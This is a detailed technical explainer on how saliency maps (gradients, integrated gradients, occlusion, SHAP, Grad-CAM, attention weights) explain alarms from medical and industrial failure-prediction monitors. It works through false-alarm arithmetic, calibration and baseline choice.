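# Saliency maps for failure alarms in medical and industrial monitoring

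## What does a failure monitor predict, and what does a saliency map add?

A failure monitor is a trained model that takes recent measurements from a patient or a machine and estimates the chance of a coming failure. In a hospital, the failure may be a cardiac arrest, a dangerous drop in blood pressure or sepsis (organ dysfunction triggered by an infection). In industry, it may be a pump breakdown or an overheating processor. The outcome the monitor warns of is called the failure class, and the monitor outputs the failure-class probability, a number between 0 and 1. An alarm sounds when this probability passes a threshold, and a nurse, physician, control-room operator or maintenance engineer then has to act. Here, "operator" means any of these people.

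Software computes a saliency map, also called a feature-leverage map, from the same model and measurements as the probability. The map gives each reading a score, called its attribution, for its influence on the probability. Developers attach maps to alarms because a probability alone gives the operator nothing to check. How much a map helps depends on what it measures.

### From readings to an alarm

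Pinciroli Vago, Forbicini and Fraternali (2024), in *Predicting machine failures from multivariate time series*, built monitors for a nitrogen generator, a machine that separates nitrogen from compressed air. They kept four signals: the air pressure in the sieve that does the separating, the nitrogen pressure, the oxygen concentration, and a yes-or-no flag for too much oxygen. At one reading a minute, half an hour of these signals makes a window of 4 × 30 = 120 readings. In general a window X holds N signals over T time steps, and the monitor estimates

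$$p(t) = P(\text{at least one failure between } t \text{ and } t+H \mid X),$$

where t is the present moment and H is the horizon, the distance ahead that the warning covers. The monitor needs a window because the latest reading is often uninformative. Benamirouche, Ziou and Fass (2026), in *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment*, give the example of a refrigerator whose temperature is still in its normal range but has been climbing while the compressor works hard.

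For the nitrogen generator, the failure was a sieve that did not pressurize, and the prediction horizon ranged from half an hour to five hours. Pinciroli Vago and colleagues chose the half-hour minimum to give an operator time to intervene before the failure became unrecoverable. Predictions were less accurate at longer horizons. With ten-minute windows, their random forest (a vote among many decision trees) scored 0.93 at half an hour and 0.84 at five hours on macro F1, a measure that penalizes both missed failures and false warnings.

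The hospital example is P-WIN. *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-day run in the pediatric intensive care unit of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Every 30 minutes, P-WIN took 550 variables from each patient's electronic record and estimated the risk of critical deterioration at horizons of 1 to 12 hours. Deterioration meant resuscitation, connection to a heart-lung machine, an emergency dose of epinephrine or an unplanned intubation. The team had set the alert threshold beforehand at a value that caught 80% of such events in older records. After each alert, the software suppressed further alerts for that patient for 12 hours. The alerts went to a research server and no clinician saw them, so they could not influence decisions about care.

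*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure monitor for a ByteDance cluster of graphics processors. An alarm there can lead to moving workloads, running diagnostics and inspecting the hardware by hand. The monitor raises an alarm only when at least N of the model's last K probabilities exceed a threshold. For one type of memory fault, removing this rule in a test on held-out data raised the share of faults caught from 42% to 69%, but lowered the share of alarms that were true from 61% to 29%. An alarm therefore depends on both the model and a rule that engineers added, and a saliency map for the probability covers only the model's part.

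### How a good monitor produces mostly false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of windows before a failure that set off an alarm. Specificity is the share of all other windows that do not. When an alarm sounds, the operator needs to know how likely the predicted failure is. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value measures this directly, as the share of alarms that are followed by the predicted failure.

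Take 1,000 windows, of which 2% precede a failure, and a monitor with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Failure follows | No failure follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| No alarm | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The monitor catches 16 of the 20 failures and stays quiet on 931 of the 980 uneventful windows. Yet of its 65 alarms only 16 are true, which is about 25%. With sensitivity s, specificity c and base rate π (the share of windows that precede a failure),

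$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}.$$

The positive predictive value is low because of the second term in the denominator, which counts false alarms. The uneventful group is so much larger than the failing one that 5% of it outnumbers 80% of the failing group. Perfect sensitivity would raise the positive predictive value only to 29%, while a specificity of 99% would raise it to 62%. The same monitor would reach 51% where 6% of windows precede a failure.

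These are ordinary numbers. *An Explainable Deep Learning-Based Predictive Maintenance Solution for Air Compressor Condition Monitoring* (Ciobotaru, Corches and colleagues, 2025) cites a model for truck compressors with 95% specificity and 76% sensitivity. For hospital wards, *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring Equipped With an Early Warning System* gives 2 to 6% as the expected share of patients who die or move to intensive care. A patient who stays for days supplies hundreds of windows, most of them uneventful, so the base rate per window will usually be lower than this per-patient figure, and the positive predictive value will be worse. In Philadelphia, P-WIN caught 73% of 99 events. Its positive predictive value was 4% per alert and 12% per admission, so reports of positive predictive value should state the unit they count.

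A strong headline score does not rule any of this out. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (Singla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eight sepsis monitors. One, Sepsis Watch, scored 0.91 to 0.96 on the usual measure of ranking, which is the chance that a case with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. The area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly its positive predictive value averaged over all sensitivities, was only 0.18 to 0.25.

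Engineers can improve a monitor's positive predictive value by raising the alarm threshold, but the monitor then misses more failures. ByteDance, where each false alarm triggers expensive work, tuned its production system this way, and Sun and colleagues report that 80% of its alerts were correct. An intensive care unit can tolerate fewer misses, because a missed event may be a cardiac arrest.

### What the probability leaves open

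An operator can rely on the output probability to decide which alarms to ignore only if the model is calibrated, meaning that a failure follows about 30% of all windows with an output of 0.3. Training often destroys this property. Because failures are rare, Pinciroli Vago and colleagues discarded uneventful windows from the training data until the two classes were about equal in size. If a model is calibrated on such data and then runs where 2% of windows precede a failure, an output of 0.9 corresponds to a real chance of about 16% by Bayes' rule. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) reports the same kind of mismatch for a space-launcher fault detector, with faults making up 75% of the training cases and 15% of those in use. It notes that the mismatch could be corrected if the true share of faults were known, but that this share is hard to estimate in practice.

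Singla and colleagues found that the sepsis studies rarely reported calibration. P-WIN's calibration was moderate, and its highest predicted probabilities were too high. Tweedy and colleagues consider this acceptable because the model only has to trigger alerts at a preset threshold. That seems right for alerts, but not if a nurse is shown the number as a patient's chance of deterioration.

Calibration also makes the predicted probabilities look low. In *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a calibrated hospital monitor with an event rate of 4.4% first used an alarm threshold of 0.72. Only 621 of 160,748 windows reached it, and the alarms detected 13% of the stays in which patients deteriorated. The threshold that best balanced true alarms against missed ones was 0.153. At that threshold, 28% of the windows that raised an alarm were true alarms,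 close to the worked case above.

If the monitor is perfectly calibrated, its probabilities help rank alarms, since one at 0.6 deserves more attention than one at 0.15. But a calibrated 0.25 means that one in four windows with that score precedes a failure, and the score can't be used to tell which. Two patients could both score 0.25 when one's blood pressure has been falling for twenty minutes and the other's cuff has slipped and is recording low values. A nurse at the bedside could tell them apart in seconds if she knew which reading to look at.

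### What the map shows

A saliency map might fill this gap. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, define it as a grid of the same shape as the window. For N signals over T time steps, the grid has one score for each signal at each step. Each score measures relevance to one chosen output of the model, which for an alarm is the failure class. *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks* (2026) uses the same kind of grid for failing radio links, filled with SHAP values, a widely used attribution that divides a prediction among its inputs.

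The scores measure leverage, or how much the readings influence the monitor's output. Suppose the nitrogen generator's monitor outputs 0.40, and outputs 0.10 once software replaces the last five minutes of nitrogen pressure with typical values. Those five readings together had a leverage of 0.30. The typical values are the baseline, which represents the absence of the readings, and a different baseline can give a different result. As a picture, the map would have four rows and thirty columns, with the influential cells dark. The next section gives the formulas, which vary by method.

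Many displays are coarser than that. Tweedy and colleagues show a ranked list of the ten variables that contributed most to one P-WIN alert, which came 62 minutes before a child's unplanned intubation. Pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation ranked high. The list looks sensible, but the team did not test whether such explanations help anyone.

### What the monitor used, what causes the failure, and whether the alarm is right

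People take a map as evidence about all three of these things. It computes only the first, and even that imperfectly.

A saliency map's faithfulness is how well it reflects what the monitor used, and its plausibility is how well it agrees with what an expert would expect. A map can have either without the other. Suppose a sepsis monitor has learned to react to the fact that a doctor ordered a blood test, whatever the result. A faithful map will highlight the order, which will look absurd to a physician but is useful because it exposes the flaw. A map that highlights falling blood pressure instead will look excellent but be wrong about the monitor. Ismail and colleagues explain why expert approval cannot show that a map is faithful. Even when experts know which readings carry information about the outcome, an accurate model does not have to use them. They add that time series don't allow even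 the rough visual check possible with a photograph, where a viewer can at least see whether the highlighted patch lies on the object.

Published papers often treat what a monitor used to predict a failure as a cause of that failure. *Research on Milling Machine Predictive Maintenance Based on Machine Learning* (2025) presents SHAP as important for understanding the failure mechanism. It also names heat-dissipation failure, power failure and overload as the main causes of machine failure because they correlate with it, but these are types of machine failure, so some correlation is guaranteed by definition. A monitor trained to predict will use anything that helps it predict. Of P-WIN's 550 variables, 335 concern medication. A drug that doctors give to children who are already getting worse can receive a high attribution, even though withholding it would help nobody. *Progress in sepsis prediction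 models* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that prediction models mainly capture correlation, while treatment decisions need causal knowledge.

P-WIN provides a check on the causal reading. Tweedy and colleagues also ran a version with 12 variables, which caught 69% of events, compared with 73% for the larger model, a difference within the range of chance. For the same child, the smaller model's explanation lacked pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. Both models were assessing the same child, so the two explanations cannot both be complete lists of what was going wrong in the child's body; each describes its own model. Tweedy and colleagues see the contrast as a point in favor of the larger model because its explanations are more individual. They may be right, but this is a judgment about plausibility.

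Computing a saliency map does not change a monitor's predictions, although Ciobotaru and colleagues write that explanations add "trustworthiness" to those of a compressor monitor. In the worked case, all 65 alarms would come with a map, including the 49 false ones. The software builds each map from only the model and the window, so the map adds no information about the outcome beyond what they already contain. It can direct a person to a reading that she can interpret using outside knowledge, such as knowing that the cuff has slipped. That would be a real benefit, but only experiments with operators can show how often it happens.

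### Two predictions under one name

The phrase "failure prediction" has two meanings in the literature, which causes part of the confusion. P-WIN and the nitrogen monitor predict that a patient or a machine will fail, while other systems predict that a model will fail. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), for example, forecasts when the model that controls a robot is about to fail at its task. For a hospital or industrial monitor, this second kind of prediction would estimate whether the monitor itself is wrong about the current window of data.

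A few clinical systems attempt both. COMPOSER, one of the sepsis monitors that Singla and colleagues reviewed, can return "indeterminate" instead of a risk to avoid needless alarms. It can't decide this from the failure-class probability alone. When a calibrated monitor outputs 0.25, three in four such windows should pass without a failure, so a false alarm doesn't show that the probability was wrong. To identify a mistaken probability, a system needs other evidence, such as a loose sensor or a patient unlike any in the training data.

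## How is the influence of each reading on the failure probability computed?

Every method below starts from a trained monitor F and one window of readings. For the nitrogen generator, the window holds 120 readings, x₁ to x₁₂₀, from which F computes the failure-class probability p. Software can rerun F on altered windows and, if F is a neural network, can also compute derivatives. The methods differ in how they alter the window and how they divide the resulting change in output among the readings.

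### The gradient

The gradient score of reading i is the slope

$$g_i = \frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i},$$

which is the change in p per unit change in that reading while the others stay as they are. For a neural network, one forward run and one backward run give all 120 slopes, so this is the cheapest map. Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, describe the classic saliency map as the magnitude of this slope. Without its sign, an operator can't see whether a higher reading would raise or lower the risk. Slopes also depend on units: a slope per bar of pressure and a slope per percent of oxygen are comparable only after rescaling.

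A more serious weakness of the gradient is that it can be zero for a reading that strongly affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns x no influence, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. In a monitor whose output levels off like this, a pressure far beyond the danger level would look irrelevant. The output of a random forest, like the one Pinciroli Vago and colleagues used, changes only in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and a gradient map of it would be blank.

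### Explaining the probability or its log-odds

A neural monitor usually computes an unbounded score z first and then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The score z is the log-odds. It is 0 at p = 0.5, about 1 at p = 0.73 and about 4.6 at p = 0.99. Software can explain either quantity, and the chain rule connects the two gradients:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}.$$

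The factor p(1−p) is 0.197 at p = 0.73 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. If the readings have the same slopes on the log-odds at both probabilities, the map for the probability is about twenty times fainter at 0.99. On a fixed color scale, the most urgent alarm would therefore get the palest map, and a nurse could take that to mean that little evidence supports it. Many displays scale each map to its own maximum, which hides the fading because the factor is the same for every reading in the window. But then the nurse can't compare the strength of evidence between two alarms.

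*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) derives the same factor for one class of a multi-class network, omitting the terms from other classes. It notes that the inventors of DeepLIFT, another attribution method, recommend explaining the score before the squeezing step. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifiers that combine several kinds of data, uses the raw score of the predicted class for this reason.

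A network with separate outputs for "failure" and "no failure" computes a raw score for each, and the failure probability p depends only on the difference between them. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) points out that adding the same amount to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. If that amount varies with the readings, however, it changes a map built on a single raw score. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) likewise finds that such maps can be very different for two networks with the same probabilities. The log-odds avoids this problem because it is the failure score minus the no-failure score, so any amount added to both cancels.

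Log-odds therefore seems the better quantity for a two-outcome monitor, though it is harder to read. An increase in log-odds from −3 to −1 raises the probability from 5% to 27%, while an equal increase from −1 to 1 raises it from 27% to 73%. A display should state which quantity its scores refer to, which research papers often don't do. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which tested image classifiers, reports that attribution methods generally don't clearly distinguish the two, and that gradient-based maps vary considerably depending on which is used. For time series, *TIMING* (2025) defines integrated gradients on the class probability.

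### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to avoid the flat-slope problem. The software creates a series of windows that move in a straight line from a baseline window x′ to the actual window x, computes the gradient at each, averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the distance that each reading moved:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

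Here F can be the probability or the log-odds, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual window. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0 and a reading of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½, so the method attributes ½ × 2 = 1, the whole output, to the reading.

The exact scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Software can only approximate the integral with a finite number of steps, so the sum also serves as a test of the approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, and they advise developers to check it and add steps if it is off. A translation network that responded very unevenly along the path needed 100 to 1,000. This check confirms only the arithmetic, since scores that credit the wrong readings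 could add up to the same total.

Because of the factor (x_i − x_i′), a reading that equals its baseline value always scores zero, even if the monitor relies on it heavily.

### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces a group G of readings with baseline values and records how far the output falls:

$$\text{Occ}_G = F(x) - F(x \text{ with } G \text{ at baseline}).$$

The 0.30 leverage reported in the first section for five minutes of nitrogen pressure is an occlusion score. Occlusion needs no derivatives, so it also works on random forests and on monitors whose vendor does not disclose the model. If each reading is its own group, the nitrogen window takes 121 model runs, one for the original window and one for each of the 120 altered copies. Ismail and colleagues also describe grouping several signals at one time step, or several neighboring time steps, which reduces the number of runs.

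Occlusion scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. If two readings matter only in combination, removing either one cancels the whole effect, so both get full credit for it. Two readings that carry the same information both get a score of zero, because removing just one has no effect.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Imagine starting from a window of baseline values and restoring the real readings one by one in random order. Each time, reading i changes the output by some amount, and its Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders. For d readings, where v(S) is the output when only the readings in set S are present,

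$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

N is the set of all readings, and the fraction is the chance that exactly the readings in S come before i. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that many researchers favor this formula because it is the only one that meets four conditions: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable readings score the same, a reading that never changes the output scores zero, and a reading's score in a sum of two games is the sum of its scores in each game. But the proof takes v as given, and v depends on what counts as an absent reading.

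An exact calculation requires running the monitor on every possible set of present readings, which for 120 readings means 2¹²⁰ runs, or about 10³⁶. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 readings. SHAP is a family of methods that avoid running every set. Its general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, runs the monitor on a random sample of sets and fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which readings were present. The formula's coefficients are the scores. They are estimates of the Shapley values, and would equal them exactly if the fit used the right weights and all possible sets. TreeSHAP, a version for decision-tree models, uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly.

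Grouping readings into fewer, larger pieces also makes the computation manageable. In *timeXplain*, Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues (2020) cut a time series into slices of nearly equal length and apply KernelSHAP to the slices. If engineers cut each of the nitrogen generator's four signals into three ten-minute slices, they would have 12 pieces and need only 4,096 runs for exact values. However, they would lose resolution, since a two-minute pressure drop would share one score with the eight ordinary minutes in its slice.

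### Two sensors that report the same thing

Suppose two sensors measure the same pressure in a pump. The monitor's log-odds of failure are −3 when neither sensor reads abnormal and +1 when one or both do, so the failure probability rises from 0.05 to 0.73. Both sensors now read abnormal, and the alarm sounds.

When the software occludes only sensor A, the log-odds stays at +1 because B is still abnormal. The same happens with B, so each sensor scores 0. Occluding both lowers the log-odds by 4, so pressure accounts for all of the alarm. But a control-room operator who looked at this map would conclude that pressure had nothing to do with it. She might search the temperature and vibration readings for the cause, find nothing, and dismiss a true alarm.

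Shapley values handle this case better. If A is added first, it contributes 4 and B contributes 0, and the contributions are reversed if B is added first. Each sensor therefore averages 2, and together they explain the full rise from −3 to +1. If A turns out to be stuck, the log-odds without it is still +1, because B alone raises it by 4. But an operator who sees A's score of 2 might think that half of the evidence for the alarm has gone.

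The methods diverge further if the two readings differ slightly. Let a and b run from 0 (normal) to 1 (fully abnormal), let the log-odds be −3 + 4·max(a, b), and suppose a = 1 and b = 0.9. With a baseline of 0 for both sensors, the scores on the log-odds are:

| Method | Score of A | Score of B | Computation for a 120-reading window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 0 | 1 gradient |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 0 | usually 20 to 300 gradients |
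| Occlusion, one sensor at a time | 0.4 | 0 | 121 runs |
| Exact Shapley values | 2.2 | 1.8 | about 10³⁶ runs |

Integrated gradients gives A all the credit because a is the larger value along the entire path. Sundararajan and colleagues report a similar difference between their method and Shapley values for the smaller of two numbers, and call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective". All the rows are calculated correctly, but the Shapley row is the most useful for an operator who wants to know which instruments to inspect, because only that row shows B carrying substantial evidence.

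Such redundancy is normal in monitoring. For example, the nitrogen generator's monitor receives both the oxygen concentration and a flag for too much oxygen. Consecutive minutes of one signal are also largely the same, so occluding single readings can produce a nearly blank map even when the signal has an obvious trend. Engineers can detect this problem with little extra computation by also occluding whole signals and groups of related sensors.

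### What the reading is compared with

All of these methods except the plain gradient compare the window with a baseline, and their scores can depend heavily on which baseline is used. Suppose a simple monitor raises the log-odds of failure by 0.05 for each 1 mmHg fall in systolic blood pressure (the upper of the two usual figures), whatever the other readings are. Integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values then all give the same score, −0.05 × (reading − baseline). A patient with chronic high blood pressure, whose reading is usually 150, now has a reading of 110.

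| Baseline | Value (mmHg) | Score for the reading of 110 | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5.5 | How does the risk differ from that at no blood pressure? |
| Average patient in the unit | 105 | −0.25 | How does it differ from that of a typical patient here? |
| Healthy cohort | 120 | +0.5 | How does it differ from that of a healthy person? |
| This patient's normal state | 150 | +2.0 | How has it changed since this patient was stable? |

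All four rows use the same monitor and reading, but the blood pressure counts as strongly reassuring in the top row and alarming in the bottom one. A nurse who wants to know what has changed needs a comparison with the patient's own normal state. An engineer investigating why a monitor ranks one patient above the others may prefer a comparison with the average.

*TIMING* describes zero as the typical baseline for time series. This choice is more reasonable than the table suggests if developers have rescaled each signal to an average of zero, because the baseline then represents the average patient or machine. Readers can't tell from the label "zero baseline" alone whether the signals were rescaled. Even rescaling doesn't help with a heart trace. Getnet and colleagues point out that no physiological state produces a flat line of zeros and that cardiologists judge an electrocardiogram against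 a resting one, so their method uses a recording made at rest as the baseline. Before computing the scores, the software shifts the resting trace to match the current one as closely as possible. Otherwise the two beats could start at different points in the heart's cycle, and subtracting one from the other would create differences unrelated to the patient's condition.

A baseline of zero can even look like the disease. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) studied pressure recordings from the esophagus, treated as images. In some disorders the normal pressure waves are missing, so the abnormal parts of the recording already have low values. The factor (x_i − x_i′) is then close to zero, and those parts almost disappear from the map. The researchers instead used a generated healthy version of the same patient's recording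 as the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores account for nearly the whole output. If a monitor gives a probability of 0.30 at the baseline and 0.40 now, the scores account for only the 0.10 difference. A baseline taken from the patient's own normal state can give an output well above zero if she was already ill when the recording began, and a newly admitted patient has no earlier recording to use. A baseline from a healthy cohort is available for every patient, but the scores then mix her long-standing differences from the cohort with recent changes.

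The baseline also affects whether the altered windows are realistic. Mujkanovic and colleagues compare six kinds of replacement. Zeros can create sudden jumps at the edges of a slice. Using an average for each time step, or one average for the whole series, makes the jumps smaller. Two other kinds use random noise with typical values. A model may react unpredictably to these five synthetic replacements if it never saw such data in training. The sixth kind is a slice from a real series. It looks authentic, but the map then shows how the window differs from that series, so the result depends on which series the software drew.

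*Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* (Ates, Aksar and colleagues, 2020) uses this comparison as the explanation. For monitors of supercomputers, the software finds a similar recorded run from another class, such as healthy operation, and swaps whole signals from it into the current window until the monitor's classification changes. It then gives a short list of the swapped signals, with a target of three, next to their values in the recorded run. An engineer might learn that the monitor would not have reported a memory leak if free memory had not been falling.

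Replacing a reading can create a combination that the machine never produces, even if each value is realistic on its own. For example, the software might replace a high oxygen concentration with a normal value but leave the too-much-oxygen flag on. One alternative is to fill in the missing readings with values that fit those still present. Sarpong and Commey call this the conditional version, as opposed to the interventional one, which doesn't account for relationships between readings. The two agree only if the readings are independent of each other. The conditional version can mislead anyone who wants to know which readings the monitor used. It can attribute influence to the flag even if the monitor doesn't use it, because the flag indicates the likely concentration.

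Researchers have no general rule for choosing a baseline. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) computed maps of brain recordings with both a zero baseline and a random-noise baseline to see how stable the maps were. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) tried two baselines for clinical records and kept the median because it gave more faithful maps. A test like this can rule out a baseline that the monitor handles poorly, but whether to use a patient's own past or a healthy cohort as the baseline depends on what the operator needs to know.

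### Class activation maps and attention weights

Some maps come from a network's internal calculations and need no baseline. A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors along the window, and each detector k produces a strength A_k(t) at each time t. Grad-CAM, the most common class activation map, weights each detector by the average effect of its strength on the class score and adds up the results:

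$$M(t) = \max\Big(0, \sum_k w_k A_k(t)\Big), \qquad w_k = \text{average over } t \text{ of } \frac{\partial z}{\partial A_k(t)}.$$

This takes about as much computation as one gradient. Getnet and colleagues mention a system that uses Grad-CAM to show which parts of an electrocardiogram a network relied on. If the detectors combine all signals from the start, as they often do, M(t) has only one score per time step, so an operator can see when something happened but not whether it was in the pressure or the oxygen. The max also discards evidence against a failure.

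Some networks average their internal summaries of the time steps using attention weights, which add up to 1. Researchers disagree about whether these weights explain a prediction. In their favor, the network does multiply by them, and displaying them takes no extra computation. Sundararajan and colleagues object that in a network with both memory and attention, an input can also influence the output through the memory, so the weights give an incomplete picture. This objection seems right if the weights are to serve as attributions. A large weight also doesn't guarantee a large effect. If one step has a weight of 0.9 but its summary would add 0 to the log-odds, it contributes nothing, while a step with a weight of 0.1 whose summary would add 5 contributes 0.5. The summary for 14:30 may also contain information from 14:10. Developers who use attention weights should at least occlude the heavily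 weighted readings and check that the output changes.

### Why this failure and not another?

When a monitor has a single failure class, the log-odds of "failure" is the negative of the log-odds of "no failure", so the two maps are identical except for opposite signs. The failure map therefore shows what separates the two outcomes. This no longer holds when a monitor distinguishes between several failures.

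Suppose a hospital monitor computes separate scores for sepsis and internal bleeding. Low blood pressure adds 2 to both scores, and a fever adds 1 to the sepsis score only. The map for sepsis gives blood pressure 2 and fever 1. A map of the sepsis score minus the bleeding score gives blood pressure 0 and fever 1. The first map shows the blood pressure that a nurse needs to decide whether the patient is in danger, and the second isolates the fever that a physician needs to choose between antibiotics and a transfusion.

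*Class-Specific Explainability for Deep Time Series Classifiers* (Doddaiah, Parvatharaju and colleagues, 2022) introduces DEMUX, a method for producing maps that separate the classes. In its example, a classifier labels a heart trace as heart attack, cardiac arrest or normal. Maps computed separately for each class overlap so much that nearly the whole trace appears to support "heart attack", although only a burst in the middle distinguishes it from the other two classes.

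DEMUX learns a map for every class at once. Over 5,000 rounds, it replaces parts of the trace with pieces of real recordings, measures how all the class probabilities change, and adjusts the maps. One part of its objective lowers a time step's score in the predicted class's map if that step also matters to other classes, with more weight on the more probable classes. Other parts keep the class probabilities close to their original values, favor maps with few marked steps, and discourage abrupt changes between neighboring steps. Because separate attempts can produce different maps, DEMUX averages at least the last ten that preserve the predicted class.

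Doddaiah and colleagues compared DEMUX with nine other methods on five datasets and two types of network. They measured how much the class maps overlapped and how sharply the predicted probability changed when they deleted or inserted the highest-scoring steps. The second measure, called the reaction score here, has a maximum of 1. DEMUX had the best or joint-best reaction score in eight of the ten comparisons. For one network that classified heartbeats, DEMUX's maps overlapped by 0.24% and LEFTIST's by 22.5%, but LEFTIST had the better reaction score, 0.84 to 0.78. On another dataset, DEMUX had a reaction score of 0.25 and SHAP 0.92. Each dataset had only one signal, and none of the tests involved warning of a future failure.

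The overlap figure favors DEMUX because it measures what DEMUX was built to do, which may be the wrong goal when an operator first looks at an alarm. DEMUX is designed to suppress evidence shared by several dangerous conditions, but that evidence is often the best reason to go to the bedside. A multi-failure monitor could show the ordinary map with the alarm, then offer the separating map once the operator has accepted that something is wrong. P-WIN could not offer the separating map because it combines all its events into one failure class and so has no separate scores to compare.

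## How can a map explain an alarm on a signal that keeps changing?

P-WIN recalculates a child's risk every 30 minutes, and a monitor for the nitrogen generator could recalculate the risk of failure every minute. The methods described so far show which readings make the current failure-class probability high. A nurse who last saw the patient two hours ago may instead need to know which readings have made the probability rise since then.

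### High risk and rising risk

Suppose a monitor computes the log-odds of failure by adding the contributions of two signals to a constant.

| | Earlier window | Current window | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A | +2.0 | +2.0 | 0 |
| Signal B | −0.2 | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| Constant | −2.65 | −2.65 | 0 |
| Log-odds | −0.85 | +0.85 | +1.7 |
| Probability | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.40 |

Signal A could be a long-standing kidney problem and signal B the breathing rate. A map of the current risk puts A first, with 2.0 against 1.5, while a map of the rise attributes the whole rise to B. The nurse has known about the kidney problem for days, so she may dismiss an alarm whose explanation starts with it. But A still matters, because without its 2.0 the same change in B would have raised the probability to only 0.24. A display can show both maps as long as it labels them.

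Some systems raise an alarm when a signal rises, but their explanations cover only its current level. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023) describes a red alert that goes out when a patient's mortality risk, or its increase since the previous day, reaches a threshold. The accompanying SHAP plots explain each day's risk. If the increase triggered the alert, the doctor has to compare today's plot with yesterday's to find out why the risk rose.

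*Why did the prediction change?* (Wang, 2024) describes a tool that makes this comparison for a monitor of wind-turbine brake pads, whose users wanted to know, for example, why a prediction had changed drastically over a weekend. The tool sorts the monitor's inputs by how much their contributions changed between two dates and shows both values of each. For one turbine, the failure probability fell from 17.3% to 11.8% in 20 days, and the three inputs whose contributions changed most had all switched between raising and lowering the risk. The tool can also compare predictions for different distances ahead, but these come from separately trained models, so a difference in contributions may reflect the models rather than the turbine.

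Subtracting two maps works well for the monitor in the table because its contributions add up, but it works less well when signals act in combination. Suppose the log-odds are −2 + 4ab, where a is a pump's load and b is the wear on its bearing, each between 0 and 1. The load has stayed at 1, and the wear has just risen from 0 to 1. With a baseline of zero, both Shapley values were 0 in the earlier window and both are 2 now. The subtraction therefore credits the load with half of the rise, although the load did not change. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) finds that when patterns in the data drift slowly over time, repeating a static explanation at successive dates similarly does little to explain how and why a system's behavior changed.

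### Using the last check as the baseline

A better approach is to use the earlier state as the baseline. Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019) did this with integrated gradients in *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*. Their baseline window matches the real one up to the clinician's last visit, then repeats the last value known at that visit. If a patient's temperature was 99.0°F at noon, 100.1 at 1 p.m., 100.2 at 2 p.m. and 100.9 at 3 p.m., and the clinician visited at 1:30, the baseline is 99.0, 100.1, 100.1, 100.1. Only later readings that differ from the last value known at the visit can get a nonzero score. In the pump example, the load equals its baseline and scores 0, and the wear gets the full 4.

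If a patient's temperature has risen from 98°F to 102°F, integrated gradients includes the change in the monitor's output near the fever threshold of 100.4°F, even if the output's slope with respect to temperature is close to zero at 102°F.

Hardt and colleagues tested the method on intensive care records. An alert went off if the predicted risk of dying in the hospital had risen by at least half since the twelfth hour after admission and was at least 0.2. An intensive care doctor and two medical students jointly reviewed 40 alerts and judged whether the laboratory results and vital signs selected by each method showed that the patient had deteriorated. They accepted 57% of the three top-ranked items from the new method, 31% of those from plain gradients, 33% of those from attention weights and 24% of a random selection.

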